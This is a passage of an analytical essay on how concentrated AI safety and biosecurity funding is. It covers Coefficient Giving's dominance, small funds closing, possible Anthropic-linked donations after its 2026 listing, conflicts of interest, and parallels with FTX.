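A large funder can pay for projects that smaller ones would struggle to organise. Without Coefficient Giving, the $160 million for Geoffrey Irving's research organisation would have taken 19% of other funders' combined AI safety budgets expected for 2026. Oehlsen reported in September that most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving had ever made were from 2026.

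Having one funder also avoids duplicated work. If five funders each spend a month investigating the same applicant, they use five months of staff time, and the applicant has to answer similar questions five times. This duplication is a serious problem when staff time limits how much the field can spend. A funder that sees most of the applications can also compare them and notice what is missing.

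Having many funders makes it easier for a harmful project to find money. If each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous biology project, and 13 funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It matters especially in biosecurity, where a badly chosen study could reveal how to make a weapon. Funders can reduce the risk by telling one another why they rejected a proposal, though this makes their judgements less independent.

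Grantmaking systems with many evaluators can also break down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, according to Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises it. The company did not go ahead with some applications that evaluators had recommended. The fund has since set up a panel of outside organisations to advise on disputed grants.

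### Arguments for several funders

By the same arithmetic, a good but unusual project is more likely to be funded when there are several funders. If each funder independently has a 40% chance of seeing the project's merits, its chance of getting money is 78% with three possible funders, compared with 40% with one.

In October 2025, shortly before it changed its name, the largest funder called for more funders. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) said that the field's philanthropic money was concentrated in Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, and that other funders could correct their blind spots. It cited Coefficient Giving's slowness to expand technical safety grants as an example. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, started in 2023 by the former investment manager JueYan Zhang, had already been funding some of that work.

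Policy groups have another reason to want several donors. Right-of-centre groups benefit from funders whom politicians recognise as right-of-centre, and groups working on European policy benefit from European funders. Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any one source. An outside donor who gives such a group $1 million can allow Good Ventures to give nearly $1 million more.

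This kind of matching also means that a group keeping to its limit must give up money from Good Ventures if the outside donor leaves. A group with $1 million from each could lose far more than the departing donor's $1 million, unless it relaxed the rule or found another donor.

Coefficient Giving said it could typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety dollar from Good Ventures. It has an interest in attracting donors, and it did not publish its calculations. But if the estimate is right, relying so heavily on one funder leaves very valuable work unfunded. At the lower figure, $10 million from a new donor would do as much good as another $20 million from Good Ventures. This gap could not last if Good Ventures were willing to fund everything its advisers thought best.

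A dominant funder can also change what experts study. The biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos objected years ago that Open Philanthropy's money was drawing much of her field's experienced research capacity toward an extremely unlikely kind of disaster. Longtermists would reply that a small chance of an enormous catastrophe deserves attention, but scholars who disagree have few other funders to ask. In his letter for 2025, Berger warned his staff at Coefficient Giving against the "strategic funder" trap of treating grantees almost like subcontractors carrying out the funder's plan.

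The simplest argument for having several funders is that a donor can be ruined, as happened with FTX. Two funders of equal size with unrelated finances are much less likely to fail together than a single funder is to fail. If each has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, both would fail in the same year about once in 400 years. This estimate doesn't hold if they own the same shares, because a fall in the price could ruin both.

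### What Good Ventures will not support

Good Ventures used to accept almost every recommendation from Open Philanthropy, but no longer does for some kinds of work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its 2025 appeal that some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but not suit Good Ventures. Early that year Benjamin Todd gave a longer list of what the foundation had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could have feelings, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as Lightcone's website LessWrong. Good Ventures also could not fund many think tanks outside the United States, because those think tanks did not want to appear influenced by an American funder.

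Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff thought people exaggerated some of these limits. They described the boundary around right-of-centre work as fuzzy, and said Good Ventures still supported many groups that worked with Republicans. They also said they had millions of dollars available from other donors for right-of-centre AI policy but had found too few promising projects. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone disagreed, and suspected that the restrictions had discouraged people from starting such projects. Both could be right, since few founders will spend months on a proposal they expect the main funder to refuse.

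The known restrictions mostly concern AI safety and the community around it. They show that a donor can withdraw funding from a whole category of work because of its own views, even if the evidence for that work hasn't changed. Nothing similar seems to have happened in biosecurity, but a biosecurity group that lost Good Ventures' support would have far fewer other funders to approach than an AI safety group would.

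### The closing of small funds

Some small funders closed while the large ones grew. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in August 2026, after its giving had fallen from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants, averaging about $43,000 and totalling just under $35 million, and it was the first funder of many organisations.

*Closing the LTFF*, the fund managers' announcement, says that they had other work that seemed more valuable and that other funders now ran large programmes for technical AI safety, policy and career changes. Some of the grants that most excited the managers, such as those to individuals, companies and policy groups, also created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone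 Commons, and about $0.9 million will help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

The closure hardly affects the concentration index, because the fund supplied only 0.2% of the listed AI safety money in 2025. But biosecurity projects lost a fund that was open to them. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the successor will support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI, because its team sees fewer opportunities in biosecurity and has little expertise in it.

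Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can, which helps ordinary donors choose where to give, had based its recommendations on catastrophic risk on these two funds since 2023. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the group's researchers approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. They plan to assess more in early 2027. Until then, small donors who want to support AI safety or biosecurity have little advice that has been tested, although they are the donors least likely to have the same constraints as a billionaire.

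BlueDot Impact has filled part of the gap. It gives up to $20,000 for quick projects in either field and takes five days on average to decide. It also offers up to $200,000 to new organisations, and the ten projects it was advertising for founders in November were all in biosecurity. But at least $25.6 million of the $71 million BlueDot has raised came from Coefficient Giving, the largest biosecurity funder, so many of the smallest biosecurity grants may also depend on it.

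### Expected money from Anthropic

Anthropic's founders and staff could change these figures more than any existing funder. On 18 November 2026 the company set an offer price of $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began the next day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate sources of charitable money, which the table values at $83 a share.

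| Source | Value | Who decides | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Each founder | Some after about 180 days, the rest within a year |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts | About $66 billion | Mostly the employees | For many, from spring 2027 |

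The largest sum is also the least certain. In its October filing to go public, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves open who will receive the money and when. Employees have stronger reasons to follow through, because the company adds up to three shares for every one they pledge. About half of them take part, but they can leave donations for years in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement.

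The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, so their pledge covers about 1.35 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $1.35 billion, which is more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading. Five days later they were trading below the $83 offer price (Dina 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*), and the pledge had lost more than $38 billion in value.

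Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety or biosecurity. The Transformative AI Fund's announcement cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to intended giving. Ransohoff expects much of the early spending to be aimed at making the transition to advanced AI go well. But Anthropic's own recent commitments include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. It also gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and none of these sums is mainly for biosecurity.

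The founders may also have broader aims than reducing catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) traces the pledge to an essay by chief executive Dario Amodei about AI's dangers and the duty of people who get rich from it to address its economic effects. Amodei was especially worried about extreme concentration of wealth. Global health and animal charities are also preparing to ask for the money.

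AI safety seems likely to get more than biosecurity, since the donors know it best and many joined Anthropic because of it. They also know that AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, which could lead some of them to support pandemic defences, as the OpenAI Foundation has. Biosecurity has so little funding that even minor interest from these donors would matter. If the founders gave away $112 billion evenly over 20 years, with 10% for AI safety and 1% for biosecurity, AI safety would gain $560 million a year, or 30% of its expected 2026 funding. Biosecurity would gain $56 million a year, or 23% of its expected 2026 funding.

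Whether this money would make the field less concentrated depends on what counts as a separate funder. If 1,000 Anthropic employees and founders each gave AI safety $2 million in a year, the index would fall from 0.33 to 0.08. If their $2 billion counted as one source, because it all depended on Anthropic's share price, the index would rise to 0.35.

### Conflicts of interest

Donors with Anthropic shares would be funding work that could affect the company's value. Strict rules or a long pause in AI development might lower the value of their remaining shares, while technical research that helps Anthropic sell safer models might raise it. Some people in AI safety therefore expect the new money to favour technical work and avoid groups that want to stop the companies. This could happen even if donors act in good faith, because someone who chose to work at Anthropic probably already believes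 that careful companies should build advanced AI.

Giving away the shares would not end the founders' influence over the company. Sataua reports that the seven will together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Each can keep a say in how those votes are cast while holding only 2% of the shares they had when the company went public. The founders could therefore be the field's largest donors while in charge of a company the field is supposed to scrutinise.

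Other funders have tried to avoid this problem. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that they have no financial interest in AI policy. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake to an unnamed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to a spokesperson cited in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

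### How far Anthropic resembles FTX

The clearest similarity to FTX is that many donors' wealth again depends on one company. FTX's four main donors all owed their wealth to Bankman-Fried's businesses, and Anthropic's founders and employees all hold Anthropic shares. The Anthropic donors' different opinions would protect a grantee if one donor changed their mind, but not if the share price crashed.

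Organisations are also planning for money that has not arrived. Coefficient Giving is expanding its grantees partly so that they can use new donors' money, and the Transformative AI Fund is also counting on those donors. Open Philanthropy lowered its standards when it expected billions from the Future Fund, and raised them again after the collapse. Another shortfall could occur even while funding is rising. If AI safety groups grew until they needed $3 billion a year and donors supplied $2 billion, a third of their budgets would go unfunded, although the field would have more money than ever. Alexander Berger, quoted by Pollard, does not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", but grantees will turn to it first if the new donors hesitate.

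The differences between FTX's gifts and donations from Anthropic employees are just as important. FTX's gifts came largely from accounts that held customers' deposits, so the bankruptcy estate could demand them back. An Anthropic employee who donates shares gives away personal property. Once a charity has sold the shares, a later fall in their price does not reduce the cash it holds. Anthropic also has a real business, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and as a listed company it must publish its accounts. Grantees can watch the share price and slow their hiring when it falls, whereas FTX's grantees had nine days' warning at most.

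A fall in Anthropic's value could do more damage than the loss of FTX in one respect. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, so it could help when the Future Fund disappeared. Today the OpenAI Foundation's endowment is a stake in OpenAI, Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and most of the expected new donors work for AI companies. A crash in AI shares could reduce all these donors' giving at the same time, and Moskovitz's holdings in Meta might fall too. If shares crashed because AI progress had disappointed investors, AI safety might also seem less urgent, and its funders would have less reason to worry about the lost funding. Biosecurity would lose money from the same donors, although most of the danger from pandemics would remain.
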